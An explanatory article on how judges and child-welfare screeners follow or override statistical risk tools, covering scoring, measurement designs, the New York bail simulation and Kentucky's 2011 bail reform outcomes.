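# How judges and child welfare screeners override risk tools: field evidence from Kentucky, Virginia and Allegheny County

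## What a risk tool does, and how a field study measures its effect

A risk tool is a statistical formula or model that turns facts about a person or family into a score for the chance of a later event, such as a new arrest or a child's removal from home. Courts in the United States use risk tools when they set bail, choose sentences and grant parole, and some child welfare agencies use them to sort reports of suspected abuse. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) counted 28 states that used them at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did. Almost everywhere the score is only advice, and the decision is made by an official who may or may not read it.

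Detailed evidence on whether the advice improves decisions comes from three places. In Kentucky, judges decided whether to release people awaiting trial and whether to make them pay bail first. In Virginia, judges decided whether to send people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies to jail or prison, though prosecutors shaped many of those sentences through plea agreements. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, supervisors at a child abuse hotline decided which families to investigate, based on recommendations from the call screeners who take the reports.

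The aims also differed. Lawmakers in Kentucky and Virginia wanted to incarcerate fewer people, according to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). Officials in Allegheny County wanted more accurate and more consistent screening, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). So a tool that changes who goes to jail in Virginia without reducing the total has missed its target, but one that changes which families get a visit in Allegheny County may still achieve the county's aim even if the number of visits stays the same.

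### From facts to a decision

In an invented example, police arrest a man named Reed for shoplifting. He is already awaiting trial on another charge, has one old conviction, and missed a court date last year. A court employee enters these facts in a checklist.

This checklist is the part of the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent bail tool, that predicts missed court dates. The points come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that supports the tool's users.

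| Fact | Possible points | Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 0 for none, 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 2 |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 4 |

The tool then converts the total to a score from 1 to 6. Reed's four points give a score of 4. Three points would also have given a 4, and five would have given a 5. The score is a rank, so a judge can tell from it that people like Reed miss court more often than people with a 3, but not how often they miss it.

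A recommendation is the action that a law or policy attaches to a score, and the arithmetic behind the score doesn't determine it. Courts that adopt this tool must first write a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix. Suppose that Reed's county recommends release without bail for scores of 1 to 4 and cash bail for 5 and 6. Reed, who scored 4, would be recommended for release without bail. If the county instead set the cutoff for release at 3, the recommendation would be cash bail. Statistics can't settle where to set the cutoff, because that depends on how many missed court dates the county will accept to keep one more person out of jail.

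Finally, the judge notices that Reed has no fixed address and sets bail at $1,000. This is an override, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation.

All three places follow the same four steps, but in different ways. Kentucky law made release without bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk. In Virginia, a prosecutor or probation officer added up the points on a worksheet, and a low total meant a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet. Allegheny County has automated more of the work. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes how call screeners check the names in a report against the county's data warehouse before they generate a score. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate.

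Most of the tools used in courts are similar to Reed's table, though public debate often describes them all as artificial intelligence. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), found only one criminal justice agency that used advanced machine learning for such predictions, the Pennsylvania parole board. Simpler tools may be almost as accurate. Stevenson and Doleac cite a test in which a rule with two inputs, age and earlier missed court dates, predicted nearly as well as machine-learning models with 64 inputs.

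### Three questions about one tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about risk tools that people often treat as one: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than the official, and whether the official decides better with the tool than without it. They point out that an answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

Researchers usually measure how well a risk tool predicts with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For six pretrial tools, a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but far from perfect. These values show how well the tools predict the outcomes that courts record, such as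 arrests, which don't always match the crimes people commit.

Comparing the tool with the official is harder because judges' predictions aren't recorded, only their decisions, and they may have jailed somebody for reasons other than risk. Researchers also can't know whether a detained person would have missed court if released, a problem called selective labels. The evidence is mixed and depends on which tool researchers compare with which judges.

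How officials make decisions with a risk tool has been studied less. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that this question had been overlooked, while research on the accuracy and fairness of the tools' recommendations was growing fast.

Notation from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi helps separate a tool's accuracy from its effect on judges' decisions. Y is what actually happens, and X is the recorded facts. The tool's prediction is f(X), and the judge's is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information missing from the data, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. Predictive validity is how close f(X) is to Y. Comparing the tool with the judge means testing whether f(X) or g(X, U, ε) is closer to Y. But the effect of giving the judge a tool is the difference between the decision the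 judge makes alone and the one the judge makes after seeing the recommendation. Ideally the judge would keep using U and let the tool cancel out ε, but this is not guaranteed.

### Why a better prediction may not give a better decision

Suppose we could learn afterwards which decision was right in each of 100 cases. A judge working alone gets 70 right, and the tool's recommendations are right in 76, so the tool predicts better than the judge. The two agree in 74 cases (both right in 60, both wrong in 14). In the other 26, the recommendation is right 16 times and the judge 10 times.

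Suppose two such judges use the tool, and each follows it in 10 of the 26 disagreements. One follows it in 10 cases where it is right and makes 80 correct decisions, more than the judge or the tool would make alone. The other follows it in the 10 cases where the judge's own view was right and makes 60 correct decisions, fewer than without the tool.

Both judges have followed 84 of 100 recommendations, so each has a compliance rate of 84%. That rate doesn't measure the quality of their overrides or the tool's influence on their decisions. A judge who has never looked at a score still complies whenever her decision happens to match the recommendation. In Allegheny County, hotline staff followed 61% of the default recommendations to investigate during roughly the first two years of the tool's full use, according to the county's Department of Human Services. Staff would surely have investigated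 some of those families without the tool.

The two judges differ in which cases they override. Selective override means overriding more often in some kinds of case than in others, so that the people affected differ systematically from the rest. Suppose a judge receives 100 recommendations for release, 50 for people charged with theft and 50 for people charged with assault, and overrides 5 of the theft recommendations and 35 of the assault recommendations. The overall compliance rate is 60%, but it is 90% for theft and 30% for assault, so in practice the county has one policy for people charged with theft and another for people charged with assault.

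Selective override can be a good thing if the judge knows something about the assault cases that the checklist leaves out. It can also come from prejudice or from a habit of reacting to the most vivid details in the file. Or the judge may accept the prediction but care about something else. In Virginia, for example, youth raises the risk score, while courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the journal version of their earlier paper, concludes that Virginia judges departed from the recommendations "in systematic ways", which suggests that they had other objectives.

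The pattern can arise even when no official treats two groups differently, if the judges who follow the tool and the judges who ignore it hear cases from different populations. The economist Albright, who studied Kentucky, found that differences among decision-makers in following lenient recommendations had the unintended effect of widening the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

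### Four ways to measure the effect

Nobody can observe the same judge deciding Reed's case both with and without the score, so field studies compare groups of cases. They compare decisions made with the tool to the status quo, meaning how officials decided before the tool or decide without it.

A researcher who counts missed court dates among everyone arrested, including those in jail, doesn't have to guess what the jailed people would have done if released. Stevenson and Doleac measured new convictions in Virginia this way, counting from sentencing so that the result would reflect any crime prevented by time behind bars. But the researcher needs a believable estimate of what the group's results would have been without the tool, and the four common designs get that estimate in different ways.

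The simplest method is a before-and-after time trend, which compares the results after a tool is introduced with what the earlier trend predicted. Suppose that judges in Reed's county released 56%, 58% and 60% of low-scoring defendants without bail in the three years before the tool was introduced, and 66% in the year after. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 62%, so the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. But this estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. This is a problem in Allegheny County, where officials launched the tool together with new rules on which families must get a home visit and a larger role for call screeners in recommending decisions.

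Difference-in-differences accounts for such changes by adding a second group that the tool does not cover. Suppose the release rate for covered defendants in Reed's county rose from 60% to 66%, while the rate for people whose charges the policy excluded rose from 40% to 45%. The estimated effect is (66 − 60) − (45 − 40), or 1 percentage point. The other 5 points of the increase are not counted as the tool's effect because the release rate rose by the same amount in the group it did not cover.

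This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers can't verify this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. They can also check whether the mix of cases shifted when the tool arrived, since a prosecutor could respond to a new policy by changing the charges. Stevenson and Doleac made both checks in Virginia and found no sign of a problem. Even so, a separate shock to one group in the year of adoption would be hard to detect.

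Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below the score cutoff. It needs a finer scale than Reed's, so this hypothetical example uses a longer checklist, on which 30 points or fewer brings a recommendation of release. Judges release 58% of people with 30 points and 50% of people with 31. If the release rate normally falls by 1 percentage point for each extra point of risk, the recommendation accounts for the other 7 percentage points of the gap. People on either side of the cutoff should otherwise be nearly alike, unless the person filling in the form lowers a sympathetic defendant's score to get a release recommendation. Researchers check for this by looking at whether scores cluster just below the cutoff, or whether age or criminal history changes abruptly there.

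The design gives a convincing estimate of the effect at the cutoff, but no estimate for people far from it. More importantly, everyone in the comparison has a score, so the design can't compare decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it. Judges might release more people just under the cutoff and fewer just over it, which would create a wide gap between the two groups without changing the total number of releases. Stevenson and Doleac found something close to this among nonviolent offenders in Virginia.

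In a randomised trial, decision-makers see the score only in randomly chosen cases. If judges release 62% of 500 people whose scores they see and 60% of 500 whose scores they don't, the estimated effect of showing the score is 2 percentage points, with no need for assumptions about trends or cutoffs. The usual weakness is a small sample. With 500 cases in each group, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the trial couldn't reliably distinguish a true effect of 2 points from no effect. If the same judge hears both kinds of case, habits picked up from the scored cases may also carry over to the others and shrink the difference.

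Randomised trials of risk tools are rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first trial in which judges received risk scores in real cases. It covered 1,891 cases. The judges followed about 70% of the recommendations, but their error rates in predicting new offences did not differ significantly between cases with and without scores. Allegheny County decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, and its evaluators instead compared children reported before the tool's launch with those reported after.

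## The gains that simulations predicted, up to 2017

Before there were many field studies, researchers estimated the value of risk tools with policy simulations, which use past data to calculate what would have happened if the tool's ranking had decided the cases. A simulation doesn't require judges to cooperate and can cover hundreds of thousands of old cases. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known one, on bail decisions in New York City, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In the journal version (2018), they reported that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% at the same crime rate.

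"Crime" in these figures means failure to appear, which is missing a court date while released before trial. Kleinberg and colleagues used the word this way because New York law required bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The 24.7% is therefore a reduction in failures to appear. They report results for robbery, murder and other offences separately.

Local jails in the United States held more than 750,000 people at any one time, and defendants detained in New York City spent about two months in jail on average.

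### The data and the model

Kleinberg and colleagues had records on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The records covered each defendant's current charge, criminal history and whether they were released before trial, as well as what happened after release.

The model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with a series of simple questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and gives everyone on the same branch the same predicted risk. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the results. Unlike the checklist that scored Reed, the model can't be worked out by hand, but it produces the same kind of output, a probability that the defendant will miss court. The model did not use race as an input. The researchers fitted it on one random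 part of the data and tested it on another, so that it couldn't do well just by memorising old cases.

The model predicted that the riskiest 1% of defendants had a 62.6% chance of missing court, yet judges had released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, only a little below the prediction, which suggests that the judges did little to pick out the safer defendants in this group. In addition, 62.7% of those released went on to commit other new crimes.

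This doesn't prove the judges misjudged anyone's risk. A judge who thinks jail before trial is justified only when a defendant is at least 70% likely to miss court would knowingly release most of this group. In the court records, such a high bar looks the same as a failure to notice who is risky.

### What lenient and strict judges reveal

Selective labels are also a problem. Outcomes are known only for the people judges released, who, as *The Selective Labels Problem* notes, are not a random sample of everyone arrested. This affects both the model and the test of it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such data estimates something narrower than its users think. Applied to bail, the model estimates how often similar defendants miss court when a judge has chosen to release them, not how often they would miss court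 if judges released them all.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the problem by comparing judges. In New York City, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Within the same borough, courthouse, day of the week and year, defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to how lenient their judge was. So lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the difference in their results comes from their decisions.

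To illustrate the comparison, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 miss court. The strict judge has jailed ten more people and prevented four missed court appearances.

The researcher then ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, by the model's predicted risk and removes the ten riskiest, as if a judge had jailed them. If six of those ten missed court, that leaves 80 released people and 12 failures, two fewer than the strict judge had with the same number of people in jail. The researcher never has to guess what a jailed person would have done.

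The comparison also helps to separate where judges set the threshold for jailing someone from how well they rank defendants by risk. If judges differed only in their thresholds, a stricter judge would first jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency and found that this didn't happen. The second most lenient group could have made all of its additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from there. The rest were of people with lower predicted risk.

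The stricter judges jailed defendants at a rate 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient group and had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with a rate only 6.3 points higher, or a 32.9% reduction with the full 13-point increase.

One objection is that the most lenient judges might be unusually good at spotting bad risks, which would make the people they release a poor stand-in for those other judges release. Kleinberg and colleagues report evidence against this. A more basic limit is that the method can show what would happen if a lenient judge jailed more people, but not what would happen if a judge released somebody who in fact went to jail.

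### Filling in the missing outcomes

To get their headline figures, Kleinberg and colleagues ranked all defendants by predicted risk and simulated releasing them in order, starting with the lowest risk, regardless of what the judge had decided. This meant jailing some defendants whom judges had released, which removed their failures to appear from the count. It also meant releasing some whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how many of those defendants would miss court.

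They gave each of these people the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics, taken from a third part of the data that they had not used to fit or test the model. They could then calculate the number of failures at any release rate. In the simulation, releasing as many people as the judges had reduced failures by 24.7%. Releasing people until failures reached the judges' level reduced the number in jail by 41.9%. They chose these two points because neither requires deciding how many missed court dates are worth one more person in jail.

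The step assumes that two people with the same recorded facts are equally risky, even though a judge released one and jailed the other. For example, two men might have the same charge and record. One man's sister promises the judge that she will drive him to every hearing, and the judge releases him. The other man tells the judge that he plans to leave the state, and the judge jails him. The simulation would release the second man and predict that he behaves like the first.

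Kleinberg and colleagues reply that their results stay qualitatively similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about how much judges see that is missing from the data. The comparison of lenient and strict judges, which did not require filling in missing outcomes, also found that judges ranked defendants poorly by risk. This makes the headline figures more plausible, but it does not confirm their size because the comparison measured a different change in policy.

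Some defendants may have hardly any released counterparts whose outcomes can be copied. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. If nobody in a category goes free, the data contain no evidence about what its members would do if released. Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) tries five ways of filling in missing outcomes in models that predict failure to appear, and notes that all such methods depend on unverifiable assumptions.

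### What else judges may care about

The simulation scores each judge by how many people fail to appear in court. If judges also have other goals, some of the decisions it counts as errors may be deliberate, and a policy that reduces failures to appear may undermine those goals.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with two such objectives, one of which was racial equity. A model can disadvantage Black defendants without using race, because other inputs may correlate with it. In the simulation, however, the researchers could design the re-ranking to reduce crime, the jail population and racial disparities at the same time.

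The other was the seriousness of the crimes. Judges may ignore the law's narrow test and think mainly about violence, and a policy that prevents missed court dates could still release more violent people. In the simulation, however, the risks overlapped, and ranking defendants by the chance of failure to appear also reduced every other category of crime, including violent crime. A model trained on violent crime instead cut the simulated rate of murder, rape and robbery by 57.3% with no more people in jail.

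A second dataset, covering 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties, gave results qualitatively similar to those from New York. Most of the states in this dataset ask judges to consider public safety as well as flight risk, so the model predicted whether a defendant would either miss a court date or be rearrested. The New York findings are therefore harder to dismiss as a product of one city's courts or its narrow legal test.

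These checks cover objectives that a researcher can measure in court data, but not a judge's belief that jail is worse for a teenager or that somebody with small children at home deserves another chance. Stevenson and Doleac argue that conflicting objectives like these may have led earlier studies to overestimate how often judges make prediction errors. Their evidence comes from sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk scores. They expect judges to be similarly reluctant to jail young defendants at bail hearings, even though the only official purpose of jail at that stage is prevention.

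A judge who releases a 19-year-old with a high score for this reason has not misread the risk. The simulation would still jail the 19-year-old and count each prevented failure as a gain. Whether it is a gain depends on whether one agrees with the judge, who is unlikely to choose to jail the 19-year-old anyway.

Some of the apparent error appears to survive this objection. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York City judges and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This lower bound is a more cautious claim than the simulation's, and it doesn't measure how much a tool would reduce crime or jailing.

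Kleinberg and colleagues investigated why judges rank defendants poorly by training a second model to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behaviour. This model captured how judges usually treat a given kind of case, but not what influenced a particular judge on a particular day. Releasing defendants in order, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to release, produced much better results than the judges' real decisions. If judges had departed from their usual pattern because they had noticed something useful, their real decisions should have produced the better results. The researchers concluded that the unrecorded influences on judges were mostly noise, such as a judge's mood or too much weight on a defendant's appearance.

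If that is right, it's a bad sign for overrides, because a judge who departs from a recommendation is often relying on the same kind of impression. But like the main result, this finding measures quality by missed court dates, so judges pursuing an aim the data don't record could also look noisy. It also concerns judges who had not seen this model's predictions. Direct estimates of the quality of real overrides came later, from courts that had adopted a tool.

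### When the judge keeps the final decision

The simulation's other large assumption is that the ranking decides every case. Kleinberg and colleagues did not propose this as a policy, and they presented their figures as the potential gain. They wrote that judges would surely use such predictions as an aid and might not fully comply with them, but that the reasons for compliance were beyond the paper's scope. Stevenson and Doleac later observed that most economic studies up to then had implicitly assumed that algorithms would replace human discretion. By 2017, however, Kentucky judges had worked with a risk tool for years while keeping the final decision, and after an initial change they had drifted back toward their earlier practice.

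The figures also depend on the simulation's assumption that jailing a person prevents that person's failure to appear and has no later effect on crime. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that jail also affects families, makes a finding of guilt more likely and reduces later employment. If a man loses his job because he was in jail and starts stealing a year later, the simulation doesn't count the theft. Stevenson and Doleac tested for such a harmful effect in Virginia and instead found that incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. But they studied people sentenced for felonies, and a few weeks in jail before trial may work differently.

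An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the judge's overrides, even if the rest of the simulation is right. A judge hears 1,000 cases. The tool rates 800 defendants as low risk, of whom 5% would miss court if released, and 200 as high risk, of whom 30% would. Without the tool, the judge jails 100 people from each group. She releases 700 low-risk people, of whom 35 miss court, and 100 high-risk people, of whom 30 do, for a total of 65 missed appearances.

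A policy simulation keeps the number of people in jail at 200 but selects them by risk rank. All of the high-risk defendants are jailed and all of the low-risk defendants are released. Of the 800 released, 5%, or 40, miss court. The predicted gain is 25 fewer missed court appearances.

Selective labels could make this prediction wrong. The 5% comes from low-risk people whom the judge released, and nobody has observed how often the 100 she jailed would miss court if released. If she had good reasons for jailing them, and 25% of them would miss court, full compliance would lead to 60 failures and the gain would be only 5. The rest of the example uses 5% for everyone in the group.

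Now the judge gets the tool as advice. It recommends changing 200 of her decisions, by releasing the 100 low-risk people she would have jailed and jailing the 100 high-risk people she would have released. She makes 60% of each kind of change. She still jails 200 people in total, and she now releases 760 low-risk people, of whom 38 miss court. She also releases 40 high-risk people against the tool's recommendation, and the total number who miss court depends on who those 40 are.

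| What the judge does | Failures among low-risk people | Failures among high-risk people | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides without the tool | 35 | 30 | 65 | |
| Follows every recommendation | 40 | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| Follows 60% of the changes; the 40 would fail at 30% | 38 | 12 | 50 | 15 |
| Follows 60% of the changes; the 40 would fail at 50% | 38 | 20 | 58 | 7 |
| Follows 60% of the changes; the 40 would fail at 5% | 38 | 2 | 40 | 25 |

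If the 40 are typical of the high-risk group, the judge gets 60% of the predicted gain by following 60% of the changes, as one would expect from scaling down the simulation's result.

If these defendants would miss court at a rate of 50%, the judge has kept releasing the worst risks, and most of the predicted gain is lost. She may have misjudged them, or they may be mostly young and she may have knowingly accepted the risk, but the number of missed court dates is the same either way.

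In the last row, the judge spots people whom the tool rated too harshly. She does as well as if she had followed every recommendation, even though she still jails 40 low-risk people whom the tool would have released. If she had released those 40 too, she would have jailed 160 people instead of 200, and there would have been 42 failures instead of 40.

In all three cases with overrides, the judge's decision matches the recommendation for 920 of the 1,000 defendants, so a court that tracked only her compliance rate would record 92% each time. The court could learn more by checking how many of the 40 high-risk people she released came back to court, but it could not check whether the 40 low-risk people she kept in jail would have come back.

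## Kentucky, 2011 to 2016: judges changed their practice, then drifted back

Kentucky has scored people for bail since 1976, the year it abolished commercial bail bonding and set up a statewide agency to interview people after arrest. Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013) traces the first tool to the Manhattan Bail Project of 1961, which added and subtracted points for local ties, employment, education and criminal record. Officers, jail officials, court clerks and judges suggested changes over the years, but nobody tested the tool against outcomes until 2009, when researchers found that its low, moderate and high risk ratings were strongly associated with missed court dates and new arrests. Their suggested improvements led to a version with 12 questions.

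The procedure was the same in all 120 counties. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a pretrial officer visited the jail, offered the arrested person an interview, checked their answers and criminal history, and calculated the risk rating. The officer gave the rating and a recommendation to a judge or, in some rural areas, to a specially appointed trial commissioner. Judges did not have to use the rating, and according to Stevenson and Doleac they did not use it consistently.

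### House Bill 463

In 2011 Kentucky lawmakers made the score a mandatory part of the bail decision. House Bill 463, *An Act relating to the criminal justice system*, passed the House 97 to 2 and the Senate unanimously, and it took effect on June 8. The 150-page law covered much more than bail. Prisons were costing taxpayers nearly $440 million a year, and lawmakers wanted to spend less on them without increasing the risk to the public. In a summary that June, The Advocate, a journal published by the state's public defenders, described mandatory use of the assessment as the most significant advance in the law's pretrial release provisions.

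Kentucky put its new bail rules into state law in *Pretrial release and bail options* (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011). For low-risk defendants, the default is release on recognizance, which is a promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, which the defendant owes only if they break its terms. Both are forms of non-financial release, meaning the defendant is released before trial without paying cash bail. The default is the same for moderate-risk defendants, but the judge must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. The law sets no such default for high-risk defendants.

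These defaults covered defendants rated low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of those with a rating and 61% of all defendants. According to 2010 figures in The Advocate, 33% of all defendants were rated low risk, 28% moderate and 5% high. The remaining third apparently had no rating. At that time officers could rate only people who agreed to an interview and gave information the officers could verify.

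The section says that the court "shall" release these defendants, but judges kept their discretion because they still decided whether a defendant posed a low or moderate risk. By 2014 the Kentucky Revised Statutes directed the court to consider the assessment along with other factors listed elsewhere in the code. A judge who concluded that a defendant was dangerous despite a low rating could set cash bail, but according to Kentucky Pretrial Services, the judge then had to document that the defendant was a flight risk or a danger.

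The law also changed bail in ways that did not depend on the score. Many defendants who stayed in jail now earned a credit of $100 a day toward their bail, so someone with a $500 bail had to be released after five days. For people charged only with misdemeanours, bail generally could not exceed the maximum fine for the most serious charge plus court costs. Because these rules took effect at the same time as the mandatory score, it is hard to say how much of any change in the summer of 2011 came from the score alone.

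### The first effects

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied 1,030,732 Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016. The 2011 law covered the whole state at once, so there were no unaffected counties to compare. She instead looked at time trends around the law and around July 2013, when Kentucky replaced its own tool with the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that scored Reed.

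| Outcome | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Non-financial release, low risk | 35% | 57% |
| Non-financial release, moderate risk | 15% | 31% |
| Non-financial release, high risk | 5% | 7% |
| Release within three days, all defendants | 63% | 67% |
| Failure to appear | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| Rearrest before trial | 7.3% | 8% |

Non-financial release rose by 22 percentage points for low-risk defendants and 16 points for moderate-risk defendants, but only 2 points for high-risk defendants. This pattern is consistent with judges responding to the new defaults. If they had simply become more lenient that summer, the rate for high-risk defendants should have risen more.

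The increase across all defendants was 13 points. This was smaller than in either of the two groups with a default, perhaps because the overall figure includes unrated defendants.

The policy simulations had suggested that courts could jail far fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. In Kentucky, the share of defendants still in jail after three days fell from 37% to 33%, and the rate of missed court dates rose. Stevenson reports an increase of about 3 percentage points in her text, but her table shows a 2-point increase, from 7.6% to 9.6%.

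Some of these changes may have had other causes. The $100 credit probably had little effect on release within three days, because in that time it could pay off a bail of only about $300. A change in the mix of defendants is a bigger concern. Kentucky Pretrial Services reported 10% fewer arrested defendants after the law passed. If police had stopped arresting people for the most minor offences, the remaining defendants would have been riskier on average, and a larger share would have missed court even if judges had changed nothing. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as charge and criminal record, but not for unrecorded ones.

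### Free release replaced low bail

The 13-point rise in non-financial release raised the overall release rate by only 4 points because many of the people judges now released without bail would have got out anyway by paying a small amount.

Here is an invented group of 100 defendants, with numbers chosen to match Stevenson's two results.

| What happens to the defendant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
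| Released without cash bail | 25 | 38 |
| Pays cash bail within three days | 38 | 29 |
| Still in jail after three days | 37 | 33 |
| Total released within three days | 63 | 67 |

After the law, the judge releases 13 more people without bail. Nine of them would have paid bail within three days, so the law saves them money but doesn't change whether they are in jail after that. The other four would still have been in jail.

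This assumes that the judge treats everybody else as before. If she also sets higher bail for some of the remaining defendants, the law could be the reason for more than four of the 13 releases without changing the totals, because some defendants who could have paid their old bail would now stay in jail.

How much the other nine save depends on the kind of bail. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* describes three kinds: the full amount in cash, 10% of the amount, or property in which the person has equity worth twice the bail. If Reed's $1,000 bail were a 10% bond, he could leave jail for $100. Many people would benefit from not having to pay that much. But Kentucky adopted the law partly to reduce the cost of incarceration, and releasing a man without payment saves the jail little if he would have paid the $100 on the first day.

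The additional releases probably don't explain the whole rise in failures to appear. For every 100 defendants, about four more were released within three days and about two more missed court, so about half of the additional people released would have had to miss court to account for the whole increase. (If Stevenson's rates cover only released defendants, the share is still about 40%.) But during the first six months of the Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky, even released people with the worst score for failure to appear missed court only 30% of the time.

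Part of the increase in missed court dates probably came from people who would have been released under the old rules too. Some of them no longer had money at stake, which may have made them less careful about appearing. A change in who was being arrested could also have contributed. The increase in rearrests is easier to attribute to the additional releases. It was 0.7 points, so the additional releases would account for all of it if about one in six of the additional people released were rearrested.

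### The drift back

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial effect on non-financial release had disappeared, The Intercept (2020) reported from Stevenson's study. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told the outlet. They were still granting non-financial release more often than in 2010. The overall release rate fell back further, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law, according to Stevenson and Doleac.

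As judges drifted back to their earlier practice, release without cash bail remained the legal default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The default was still in the code in 2014, and parts of the 2011 wording must still have been in force in 2024, when a Kentucky General Assembly bill proposed deleting them. Over the same years, the state was also taking some bail decisions away from judges through an automatic release programme, which it introduced between 2013 and 2017, according to Albright (2025).

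An evaluator who studied only the first year would have found a large, sudden change in bail practice that matched the law's defaults. That finding could have been accurate and still a poor guide to 2016. If a county closed part of its jail because of the first-year results, and judges were jailing as many people as before three years later, the county would not have enough beds.

Stevenson's evidence is stronger on the initial jump than on the reasons for the later decline. Gradual social change can't easily explain a jump in the weeks after June 8, 2011, but a decline over four years could have many causes. Kentucky changed its risk tool during that time, and the mix of arrests may have changed again. Reporting the effect separately for each year at least lets officials see whether it is fading.

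### Early reports of success

Officials and supporters had published much more favourable accounts before Stevenson's study. In January 2013 Kentucky Pretrial Services reported that non-financial release had risen from 50% to 66%. Stevenson measured non-financial release differently and found much lower starting rates, but also found a large increase. The agency also reported that release had risen from 76% to 85% for low-risk defendants and from 59% to 67% for moderate-risk defendants, with little change in the rates at which people came to court and avoided new arrests.

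The 2011 release rates don't support the agency's conclusion that judges were following its officers' recommendations. The rates were 85% for low-risk defendants, 67% for moderate-risk and 51% for high-risk, but according to The Advocate, judges had already released 77%, 59% and 48% of these groups in 2010, before the law. The agency's overall release rates also include people who paid bail, whereas it recommended non-financial release for every low-risk defendant. A low-risk defendant who paid $500 therefore counts as released even though the judge overrode the recommendation.

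Bench & Bar, the magazine of the state bar association, cited court figures showing that the share of released defendants with no new charge had risen from 90% to 92% since the law, and concluded that people awaiting trial were committing fewer crimes.

All 120 Kentucky counties began using a new tool, the Public Safety Assessment, on July 1, 2013. A year later its developer, the Arnold Foundation, published *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), which covered 56,866 people booked into jail and released between July and December 2013. Their rearrest rate was 8.5%, compared with an average of 10% over the previous four years, and the foundation called this a 15% reduction in crime. Over the same period, the share of defendants released before trial rose from 68% to 70%.

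But some of the cases were still open. A rearrest counts as pretrial crime if it happens before the first case ends, so a defendant's final count isn't known until then. Suppose that 1,000 people have been released, 85 have been rearrested so far, and 100 others are still waiting for their cases to end. The current rate is 8.5%, but if 25 of those 100 are rearrested before their cases close, the final rate will be 11%. People whose cases take longer have more time to be rearrested, and they may face more serious charges. Comparing the unfinished 8.5% with the rate from earlier years, whose cases had nearly all closed, makes the new tool look better than it is.

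The final rate in Kentucky was in fact 11%, as Stevenson reports. A 15% fall from the earlier 10% had become a 10% rise.

The foundation knew about the problem. It left out people arrested in the first half of 2014 because many of their cases were unresolved, and it warned in a footnote that a small number of the 2013 cases remained open. It estimated that the final reduction would be between 10% and 15%, which would have meant a rate between 8.5% and 9%. It wrongly assumed that the open cases would add so little to the rate. It could have avoided this mistake by waiting for the cases to close or by giving both groups the same follow-up period, for example by counting only rearrests in the first 90 days after release.

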